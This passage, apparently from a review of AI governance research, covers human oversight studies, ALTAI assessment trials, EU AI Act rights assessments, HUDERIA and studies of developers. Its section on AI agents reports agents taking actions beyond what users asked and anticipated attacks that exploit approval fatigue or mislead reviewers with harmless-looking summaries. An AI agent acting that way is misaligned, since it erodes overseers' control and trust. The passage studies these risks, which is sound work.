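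Medical results can seem to conflict because researchers divide by different totals. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. In a trial of lung pathology software, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations. Both figures could be true of the same hospital, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of all observations. The low figure is good news for patients, but the pathologists may have been careful or the model may rarely have been wrong. To tell which, a hospital needs to know what share of the model's wrong suggestions its staff accept.

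### Conditions for effective oversight

Lawmakers have mostly required oversight without this kind of evidence. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including the EU guidelines, call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding someone who approves everything. Green argues that discretion fails because people tend to use it badly. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants.

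Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto frontline staff. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, include evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval.

The evidence is more mixed than his conclusion, since he also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his findings count mainly against human-in-the-loop arrangements. His own proposal has much in common with human-in-command, the guidelines' term for deciding whether and how to use a system at all.

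Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can change the system's behaviour or its effects, so a stop button that does nothing doesn't count.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
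- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions help explain why an arrangement fails. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation and knew that the generic AI discriminated, but in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A clearer interface would not fix that, but a separate overseer with no stake in the hiring target might. Sterz and colleagues find little in Article 14 that addresses the overseer's intentions. They also note that its list covers understanding the system's output but not its input. An overseer who can't see that an applicant's income is missing is unlikely to spot the resulting error.

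The four conditions are too vague to serve as a specification. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different degrees of control, and they don't say how effective oversight must be. An organisation could still use the conditions to decide what to measure before it sets thresholds.

### Designs that improved oversight

Some changes help people oversee a system. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had to think about a case for a while before deciding were less swayed by the system's answer, although they liked the system less. Showing overseers the system's errors during training can help them recognise such errors later. In another design, the system offers a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone; otherwise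 a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all possible answers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second left this to an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

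Approving each action worked best, but it still blocked only about 60% of the overreach. The AI reviewer blocked about 54% and the standing rules 40%. Agents completed most of the required actions under all three designs. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show which feature made the difference. For a company choosing between the designs, it is still better evidence than a general preference for user control.

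### From laboratory tasks to AI agents

These figures may not carry over to an ordinary workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the actions were overreach, whereas an overseer at work may see hundreds of good outputs before a bad one. People find it harder to stay alert for rare events, which probably makes detection rates lower at work than in the laboratory. However, professionals may detect more than crowdworkers, who lack their knowledge and have no colleague to ask.

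A field trial can measure what happens to the people affected. In *Better Together?* (2025), child protection investigators could see an algorithm's risk score for some children but not others, and the researchers tracked later harm to the children. The tool reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores. The study tested access to a score more than the ability to correct it, but reducing harm is closer to Article 14's aim than increasing the percentage of correct answers.

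Overseeing an AI agent differs from the task in the worked example, where the overseer reviews 1,000 separate decisions, each either right or wrong. An agent's steps depend on one another, so a harmless-looking step can lead to a harmful result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed faulty code when it caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects that passed the available checks, while remaining highly confident in the result. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect and misread it. An engineer could therefore help most by building tests that make silent errors visible, but this works only for errors that someone has thought to test for.

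According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who get used to prompts start approving them without looking. Microsoft argues for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. This would require less of their attention, but they would depend on the agent or another program to recognise risky actions. Google DeepMind researchers cited in the Singapore Consensus also anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or mislead reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

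*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating overseers between tasks, choosing people who do not benefit from the output they approve, and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. The first two are staffing rules that a deployer could adopt immediately. The third needs care, because disagreement will fall whether the overseer tires or the agent improves. Planting known errors among the agent's actions would help a deployer tell which has happened, since a tired overseer would miss more of them.

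## Trials of assessment lists and human rights impact assessments

ALTAI is the EU's self-assessment questionnaire, built on the seven requirements. Several research teams that used it reported that they could answer many of the technical questions from engineering work they had already done or planned. Some teams declared questions about oversight, redress and social effects irrelevant, or answered them only with a disclaimer.

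### How ALTAI works

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot of the 2019 list, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG* page. The feedback included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, according to DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI reports in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it responded by shortening the list, removing duplicate questions, separating legal obligations from recommendations, and using fewer adjectives that people could interpret differently.

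*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and warns that they need more than a yes or no. It adds that the first block of questions, on fundamental rights, requires someone who knows what protecting those rights involves, while the next block requires a specialist in cybersecurity and safety.

In the online version, the answers to some questions only describe the system, others trigger recommendations, and others let the team grade itself on each requirement. The grades run from "non-existing" to "fully adequate", so the revised list still uses at least one open-ended adjective. At the end, the team receives a list of recommendations and a chart with a score for each requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* suggests involving developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff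 who will work with the system. It doesn't suggest including the people the system makes decisions about, although the group elsewhere encourages organisations to involve everyone with a stake. The results are confidential, and the group does not guarantee that a system with good scores meets the requirements.

A team can answer most questions without showing any evidence. The table pairs three of these questions with the evidence an outsider might reasonably want.

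| Subject of the question | Evidence that would answer it | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation" | Records of tests in which staff stopped the system, with the time it took to reach a safe state | How many seconds are acceptable, and who may press the button |
| Whether low accuracy could have "critical, adversarial or damaging consequences" | A hazard analysis that lists each type of error, who would suffer from it and how badly | Which errors matter most |
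| Whether the organisation has "redress by design" mechanisms | Complaint records that show how many people complained, how long they waited and how many decisions changed | Who may complain, and what a successful complainant receives |

### Trials on cars, homes and clinics

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. Its radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a person. A separate program, called a safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data and hands control back to the driver. Eight assessors with backgrounds in software, economics, ethics and car engineering answered the list on behalf of an invented supplier, Company X, which sells the system to a carmaker. Two drafted the answers,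 two revised them with ethical questions in mind, and four from industry checked the result.

Borg and colleagues had little trouble with the questions on robustness and safety, because car engineers already have standards for these subjects, and concluded that appropriate safety and security certification would be enough to answer them. Fairness was harder, because Company X had to state its definition and ALTAI offered none to choose from. The team wrote one based on the absence of "unwanted bias", which still requires someone to decide which biases are unwanted.

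The team marked several groups of questions as not applicable. It left out those on accessibility and on whether users know they are dealing with a machine, because the carmaker designs the dashboard. It also left out all the questions on society and the environment, as too broad for a supplier of one component. These answers are understandable, but they show that ALTAI works best when a single organisation builds, sells and runs the system. If a supplier leaves a question to the carmaker, the procedure includes no check that the carmaker answers it.

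The team also skipped the question on redress, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Its own hazard analysis casts doubt on that reason, since the main danger it found was braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision. The driver behind might then need to prove why the car in front stopped. Company X plans to explain individual decisions to the carmaker on request, but it has no procedure for the driver behind.

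Company X, its fairness training and its channel for reporting bias are all fictional. The trial is good evidence that engineers can write plausible answers to most of ALTAI's questions, but it couldn't test whether a real company would do what it wrote.

*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) reports on pilots from SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people. One pilot used a smart mirror and fall sensors to support people with cognitive decline at home. Another tracked people's movements during rehabilitation exercises, and a third monitored the health of people with chronic illnesses, including while they travelled. Each pilot's leader completed the online questionnaire, and the researchers then discussed the results with developers and care providers in three workshops.

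The tool produced 43 recommendations on diversity and fairness alone. Participants found the recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. They also couldn't tell from the scores what to improve, partly because the tool's developers have not published how each answer affects the score. It is even unclear whether a high score is good or bad. Rajamäki and colleagues write that a high score goes with a high number of recommendations, which suggests it is bad, but according to the expert group's instructions, the chart shows how far a system adheres to the requirements, which suggests it is good.

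In a manufacturing trial reported in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team of business and technical staff gave its system a relatively low score for human agency and oversight. The assessment tool offered no recommendations on that requirement, so the team could not tell what the possible weakness was.

The SHAPES researchers responded by writing their own, simpler recommendations, one of which is to avoid "end-users' full trust in AI systems". This is easy to understand, but a carer still wouldn't know which fall alarms to doubt.

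In a more recent trial, a team responded to a poor oversight score without changing how anyone works. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) presents AgeX, which estimates a child's age from a dental X-ray and writes an explanation for the dentist. A neural network makes the estimate, but the explanation relies on a simpler, older formula that uses features dentists can measure themselves, such as how far the root of a tooth has closed. Seven dentists rated the texts for four patients and gave the most detailed version an average of 4.77 out of 5.

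The developers then completed ALTAI themselves, and human agency and oversight received the lowest score of the seven requirements. They replied that AgeX only assists dentists, who make the decisions, and they added a disclaimer affirming respect for human autonomy. The dentists had judged whether the texts were clear, useful and consistent with the images, but the developers did not test whether they would notice a wrong estimate. In one example, AgeX estimated that a girl aged seven years and two months was seven years and nine months old, and it rated the reliability of the estimate as high. The text mentioned the difference because her real age was on file, which would not be possible for a child without a birth record. The disclaimer did no harm because AgeX is a prototype that its developers don't plan to use in clinics, but the experiments with recruiters and lenders suggest that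 it would do little good in a clinic.

Sometimes assessors can't answer a question because they aren't allowed to collect the data. In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026) used ALTAI in a project that predicts the risk and progression of Parkinson's disease. They wanted to check whether the models worked equally well for different groups of patients, but data protection law and ethics reviews prohibited or discouraged recording ethnicity and socioeconomic status. This is another case of privacy conflicting with fairness, and rewording the question would not have resolved it.

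Saad and colleagues also asked ten of the project's developers how important each part of ALTAI was. Accuracy and privacy were among the highest-rated topics, human oversight came in the middle, and effects on society and democracy received 4.7 out of 10. The scores exclude anyone who considered a topic unrelated to the project, so a topic that nine developers considered unrelated and one considered vital would have scored 10. The researchers also multiplied a three-point scale by 10/3, which makes the lowest possible score 3.3, only 1.4 points below the score for society and democracy.

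Z-Inspection, a method developed by Roberto Zicari and colleagues, replaces self-assessment with a panel of outside experts. The panel works through scenarios of how people use a system, looks for ethical conflicts and relates them to the seven requirements. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), a panel that included philosophers, lawyers, doctors and engineers examined software used in Copenhagen to detect signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. On recorded calls, the software had recognised more cardiac arrests than human dispatchers. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't. A developer filling in a questionnaire could truthfully have reported only the result from recorded calls. A panel that studies how dispatchers react to alerts is more likely to ask whether the alerts help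 them recognise more cases, though few organisations could assemble such a panel for every system they buy.

### What the trials can and can't establish

Case studies like these are good for finding questions that fail, and often for explaining why. The SMIRK team lacked control over the dashboard, the Parkinson's team lacked data, and the SHAPES teams lacked an explanation of their scores. But the trials can't show how common such failures are, since most of the teams belonged to research projects that chose to examine themselves. Only three of the seven SHAPES pilots took part, partly because some of the others had not yet obtained ethics approval. Saad and colleagues say that their case study covers one project and does not validate ALTAI.

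None of the ALTAI trials compared assessed systems with similar ones whose developers had not used the list, so they can't show whether ALTAI reduces harm. Rajamäki and colleagues suggest that ALTAI could become standard for AI projects funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. If the Commission first introduced it for a randomly chosen half of new projects, researchers could later compare errors and complaints in the two halves.

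The best defence of ALTAI is that the expert group meant it to start discussions, not to certify systems. Its stated aims include raising awareness of risks and helping organisations check whether they have suitable procedures, and organisations are invited to add or drop questions to suit their sector. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) similarly adapts the guidelines themselves to electricity grids and buildings, and describes a shortened version of ALTAI for a "quick scan" of a system. In the Parkinson's project, the assessment prompted early discussion of fallback plans, accessible screens and the ethics of giving people a probability of disease, a benefit that a yes-or-no test of compliance would not capture.

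The defence is weaker when people use the results for purposes other than discussion. Borg and colleagues expect carmakers to demand assessments like ALTAI from their suppliers, and Rajamäki and colleagues suggest that companies could compare their results with other companies' results. If a customer wants to see the chart, the supplier has a reason to grade itself generously, and the customer has no evidence to check the grade against. An organisation that wants an honest discussion should probably keep the scores out of its sales material.

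### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure such as water or electricity supply. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. A private retailer that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't have to do this assessment, although recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

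The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints.

The last two items go further than the guidelines' three sentences on redress, because they require a city that buys benefits software to write down how people can complain. But the Act sets no minimum standard for the complaint process, so the city could meet this requirement by describing an email address that somebody checks once a month.

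The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page reproduces the procedural rules. The deployer must normally send the results to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval before using the system. If a data protection assessment already meets some of the same requirements, the rights assessment complements it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to implement the Act, must produce a template questionnaire, but had not yet done so according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, an undated guide from the compliance company Regulia. A non-profit and a public organisation have published a guide as a substitute. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, it aims to make the assessment a useful part of an organisation's decisions instead of a formality.

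The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and credit until December 2027 at the latest. The EU published the resulting amendment to the Act on 24 July 2026, as CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) records.

Organisations may well need the extra time. For the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts about how they assess risks to rights in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and social benefits. They held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. In its press release, the agency (2025) concluded that many people who work with high-risk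 AI do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically.

The sample is small and spread over five countries and five areas of use, so it can't be used to estimate what share of deployers have the problem. Van der Have (2025) notes in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a presentation of the study, that the fieldwork took place in 2024, while the EU was adopting the Act, and that interviewees were uncertain about it. Some of that uncertainty arose because the law was new, and it will fade as guidance appears. Not knowing how to assess a system's effect on, for example, the right to asylum is a deeper problem that a blank template won't solve.

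### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a more detailed method called HUDERIA. The name refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee on AI adopted this voluntary method in November 2024. The method has four parts, which an organisation repeats as the AI system or its surroundings change.

The organisation first studies the system's intended context of use to identify the risks and find out whether AI is suitable at all. It then involves the people the system may affect. Next, it assesses each possible harm to rights by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects), reversibility and probability. Finally, it writes a plan to avoid, reduce or repair the harms, including ways for people to obtain a remedy.

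The separate factors stop many small harms from hiding a rare but devastating one. Suppose a benefits system pays 1,000 people a week late and wrongly cuts off ten others, three of whom lose their homes. A count of errors would make the late payments look like the main problem. Under HUDERIA, the ten cases score low on scope but high on scale, and back pay may not undo an eviction. The method has no formula for weighing the two problems against each other, so the organisation still has to decide which to fix first, after talking to the tenants.

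### From a right to a design requirement

HUDERIA helps an organisation find harms, but engineers also need to know what to build. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a way of working this out in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013). His value hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his examples, about cages for hens, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, and then to a minimum area per hen.

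Each idea in the hierarchy is a more specific version of the one above it, which is also the reason for it. For example, a cage has a minimum area to provide living space, which in turn serves welfare. Once designers have written the hierarchy down, critics can point to the exact step they disagree with. This partly answers Mittelstadt's objection that every step from a principle to a requirement needs its own justification, because the hierarchy shows where justifications are missing, although it doesn't supply them.

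Evgeni Aizenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven applied the idea to AI in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020). Their top level contains the values behind the EU Charter, including dignity, freedom and equality, and they want designers to work out the lower levels with the people the system will affect.

A hypothetical city uses software to decide who qualifies for housing benefit. The software stops one woman's payments because it mistook a one-off insurance payout for monthly income. Article 47 of the Charter gives people whose rights under EU law are violated the right to an effective remedy. The city's lawyers could turn this into the norm that she must be able to contest the decision, and get it changed if it is wrong, before she falls behind with her rent. This norm might lead to four design requirements.

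| Design requirement | Engineering work | Legal or political judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logged inputs | Store every input, its source and the software version; rerun old decisions to check that the log reproduces them | How long to keep the data, and who may see it |
| Stated reasons | Produce the reasons from the actual calculation; test whether claimants can find planted mistakes in sample letters | How much detail the law demands, and whether any anti-fraud checks may stay secret |
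| A reviewer with power to reverse | Show the reviewer the full log and let her restore payments from the same screen | Who appoints her, how independent she is, and whether she may consider evidence the software ignored |
| A deadline | Start a timer when the complaint arrives and warn managers before it runs out | How long the deadline is, and what happens if the city misses it |

The requirements depend on one another. The woman can see the mistake at once if the letter says "your income of €2,400 is above the limit of €1,900", but she has to guess if it says only that she doesn't meet the criteria. The city can send the specific letter only if it logged the income figure, and the letter helps her only if somebody can act on her reply.

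Everything in the middle column could appear in a technical survey. Programmers already know how to build logs and timers, and the test of sample letters needs only some volunteers. The right-hand column shows why these measures aren't enough. Meeting the deadline, for example, depends mostly on money. Suppose the city receives 300 complaints a month, each review takes two hours, and a reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work. The city then needs five reviewers. If it hires four, they can handle 240 complaints a month, and the backlog grows by 60 a month. After four months, 240 complaints are waiting, a full month's work, and new ones will start to miss a 30-day deadline even though the timer works.

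The council could also decide that payments resume automatically whenever the city misses the deadline. Programming this might take an afternoon. It would protect the woman from an understaffed office, but the city would sometimes pay people who don't qualify. An engineer has no authority to accept that cost on the city's behalf.

Even all four requirements together would not fully secure the right. Article 47 also guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, and legal aid for people who need it to get effective access to justice. A review by a city employee would not count as such a hearing. In court, the woman could still use the log and the reasons to show the judge which figure was wrong.

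## Counts of available tools and studies of developers at work

An engineer building the decision log or the complaints timer for the benefits office would probably look for an existing tool first. Several research teams have counted the available tools, and others have asked developers which ones they use and what gets in the way. The counts help test one explanation for the surveys' gap on oversight and redress, which is that there is little to report. Tools for redress do seem scarce, but it is harder to judge whether tools for oversight are. The studies of developers also suggest that even when there are plenty of tools, the problems they reveal may not get fixed.

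### The OECD catalogue

The largest count uses a public catalogue from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 938 tools listed there as of 17 July 2025. These include 24 trust or quality marks, which certify that a product or organisation meets certain criteria. The catalogue labels each tool with the objectives it supports and classifies it as technical (such as a software library), procedural (such as a checklist or template policy) or educational (such as a course).

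Transparency is the tools' most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability have far fewer tools. Human agency and control, the objective closest to human oversight, is not among the three most common objectives or the three that Papademas and colleagues single out as neglected. They mention it only as a common subject of educational tools, the rarest of the three types of tool. A course on human control may help staff understand why a system needs a stop button, but it won't give engineers a way to test the button.

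The team adopted the OECD's labels without checking them, and some of the gaps depend on those labels. The EU guidelines treat explainability as part of transparency, and resistance to attack as part of robustness. Under the EU's categories, two of the three neglected subjects would therefore be counted within two of the best-served ones, and only the shortage of sustainability tools would remain. The gap in explainability is especially odd because SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, are mature and well known. A cataloguer could reasonably file either under transparency.

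Counting entries also gives very different tools equal weight. In *Tools for trustworthy AI*, the OECD tested its framework for comparing tools on four examples, including LinkedIn's fairness toolkit, which is open-source software for reducing bias, and an engineering association's certification programme, which provides codes of conduct for particular sectors. The certification programme might occupy a compliance department for months, whereas a programmer can run the toolkit in an afternoon.

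The trust marks mostly cover validation and operation, and rarely planning, design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues reasonably object that flaws are more expensive to fix once built into a system, but this part of the analysis rests on only 24 marks, under 3% of the catalogue. Late checks have an advantage for oversight, because nobody can observe how well a supervisor catches errors until there is a system to supervise. But they come too late for the first decision in human-in-command, which is whether to use AI at all.

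### Inventories of ethics and audit tools

In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) looked for a method for every principle at every stage of machine-learning development. They cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions. The tools they found were unevenly distributed and of uncertain use. Prem (2023) extended their work to more than 100 frameworks, process models and tools, and judged that ethical frameworks are good at identifying issues but less convincing on how to implement a response.

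People outside a company often discover through an audit that its system has harmed someone, so audits are a useful place to look for tools that support redress. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and sorted them by audit stage.

| Stage | Purpose of the tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
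| Standards | Decide which principles and norms to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Give auditors controlled access to a company's data or model | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without relying on the company's own access tools | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy, fairness and other behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
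| Advocacy | Organise action in response to the harm | 13 |

These numbers add up to 412, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage, and a second tally in the same paper is slightly higher for most stages. Neither discrepancy affects the overall pattern. About 3% of the tools help people act on an audit's findings, and almost none help people publish them.

The biggest category, with 184 standards tools, is less practical than its size suggests. It includes 75 statements of principles or similar documents and 41 checklists or other self-assessments, and only 8% of its tools include any code or data. A count of tools therefore partly repeats the earlier counts of principles, because it includes some of the same documents as tools for applying those principles.

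Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who carry out audits or build audit tools. External auditors often couldn't get the evidence they needed. Companies had built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access, so the organisation under investigation could decide what an auditor saw. One auditor wished for a way to compel companies to hand over their data. A journalist in the sample preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside, because a company that grants access chooses what to show. Outside analysis works for a social media feed that anyone can open, but an outsider can't generate thousands of benefit decisions to compare.

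Auditors also had trouble deciding what to measure. One from a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others found the available frameworks too vague, or too focused on fairness. The team cites an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

The 390 tools are only a sample of those available. The team searched in English, began with sources it knew from its own audit work, and found mainly Western tools. But it searched harder in categories where it had few examples, which makes the low numbers for advocacy and communication more convincing.

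### Whether the tools work

Even a category with many tools may contain some that have no effect. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined how researchers evaluate such tools in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*. They found 243 candidates, of which 145 fit their definition, and chose 27 of those for close study, reading 37 publications about them.

Most of the publications dealt with usability, or how easily the intended users can work with a tool. Only four directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which using a tool causes the outcome its designers want, such as less misuse of data. Two of the four reported on "initial effectiveness", one for a workshop guide that students used in a classroom and the other for a guide tried in a series of pilot workshops.

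A tool can be easy to use without helping the people affected by the system. A developer might use a fairness toolkit without difficulty and discover that a hiring model wrongly rejects more women than men, but if her manager refuses to delay the launch, the women are no better off. Most of the evaluations couldn't have detected this failure, because they studied one person alone with the tool. In one of them, participants read a colleague's analysis and then chose what to do, imagining that they made the decisions for their team, which left out the manager, who may be the main obstacle.

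The 27 tools were deliberately chosen to be varied, so the result isn't an estimate of the share of all tools that have evidence behind them. Companies may also have evaluated tools without publishing the results, but a hospital or bank choosing a tool can't use those results. Berman and colleagues suggest that AI could have something similar to the US government clearinghouse that reviews the evidence on which teaching methods work.

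Some limits are visible without an experiment. *Ethics as a service* (2021) points out that many tools diagnose problems without prescribing solutions, and warns that this encourages box-ticking. A library can show a bank that its false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points between two groups, but the bank still has to decide whether to collect more data, accept lower precision or withdraw the model. The University of Auckland's *Seeing like a toolkit*, a summary of a review of AI ethics toolkits, describes a lack of guidance on handling power within organisations, which is the help the developer with the reluctant manager would need.

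### What developers report

Researchers have often asked developers about these obstacles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

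The review describes progress. In studies from before 2022, developers often tested for fairness informally, or only after a public complaint. Since 2023, more of them have reported dedicated roles, regular testing and internal rules. Part of this change could come from researchers interviewing different people, but one study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

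The obstacles have been more persistent. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. More than 120 find that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, and over 100 describe tools and guidelines as too abstract for daily use. At least 81 papers must report both of the first two problems, so these often seem to occur in the same workplaces.

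These totals count papers that mention a problem, much as the reviews of principles counted documents that mention a value. A minor annoyance in one study counts as much as a complete barrier in another, so the totals don't show which obstacle is the most serious. The samples are also geographically narrow. About 130 of the papers include participants from the United States, and only nine include anyone from Asia.

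Practitioners often have to fit their checks into a schedule that a product team has already set, which leaves time for only a superficial look at bias. The problem is worse at start-ups, which are trying to survive and rarely have anyone whose job is responsible AI. Other failures come from a lack of knowledge. In one experiment with fairness toolkits, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails because other columns, such as part-time work or a gap in employment, can carry much of the same information. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check whether bias remains.

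In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked more directly what happens after a team finds a problem. They surveyed 23 practitioners and interviewed 11 others about transparency, fairness, security and privacy. Of the 34, 12 said their team had fixed the problem itself, five said a third party had handled it, and 17 said their team had left it unfixed.

The researchers also asked what had prevented a fix. Twelve people answered this question.

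| Possible reason | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix would take too long | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| The fix would probably make the system perform worse | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The fix needed more human effort than the team could afford | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| No tool automated the fix | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The fix cost too much money | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Nobody had any idea how to solve the problem | 0 | 9 | 3 |

This is only weak evidence that the obstacles are time and incentives rather than a lack of ideas. Nobody blamed a lack of ideas, but there were only twelve participants, and Baldassarre and colleagues recruited practitioners who already knew something about trustworthy AI. Practitioners may also have ideas that don't work. The participants who deleted the sex column, for example, had a bad idea about how to remove bias. This may be why practitioners report that they know what to do but also, in more than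 120 studies, that they lack expertise.

The practitioners do seem to want more detail. They gave their highest ratings to a tool for monitoring a model after release, followed by best practices for each stage of development, help with preparing data, and a handbook that matches problems to solutions. They also wanted tools to explain a finished model, although SHAP and LIME already exist. Either these methods didn't suit their systems or the practitioners didn't know about them. In the second case, a technical survey could at least tell them where to look.

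These studies, too, provide little evidence on human oversight. Baldassarre and colleagues didn't ask about it because they took their four principles from the most frequent ones in the count of 84 documents, which had no separate category for human control. Deng and colleagues name fairness testing, explainability and documentation as the tasks that researchers study most. The categories used in the early reviews have thus influenced what later researchers ask developers.

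### What makers of medical devices disclose

Interviews depend on people's memory and honesty, so documents are a useful check. In the United States, manufacturers seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance to sell an AI medical device submit a public summary. For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) retrieved 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025. They searched the summaries for keywords, then checked by hand whether each mention amounted to evidence.

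They used six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in healthcare: fairness, universality (whether a device works in other hospitals and on other equipment), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. They excluded 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and analysed the other 519, but 128 of those also had no evidence for any principle. The last column below includes the excluded summaries, assuming they had none either.

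| Principles with evidence | Summaries | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| One | 151 | 29.1% | 13.7% |
| Two | 112 | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Three | 90 | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Four | 35 | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Five | 3 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Six | 0 | 0% | 0% |

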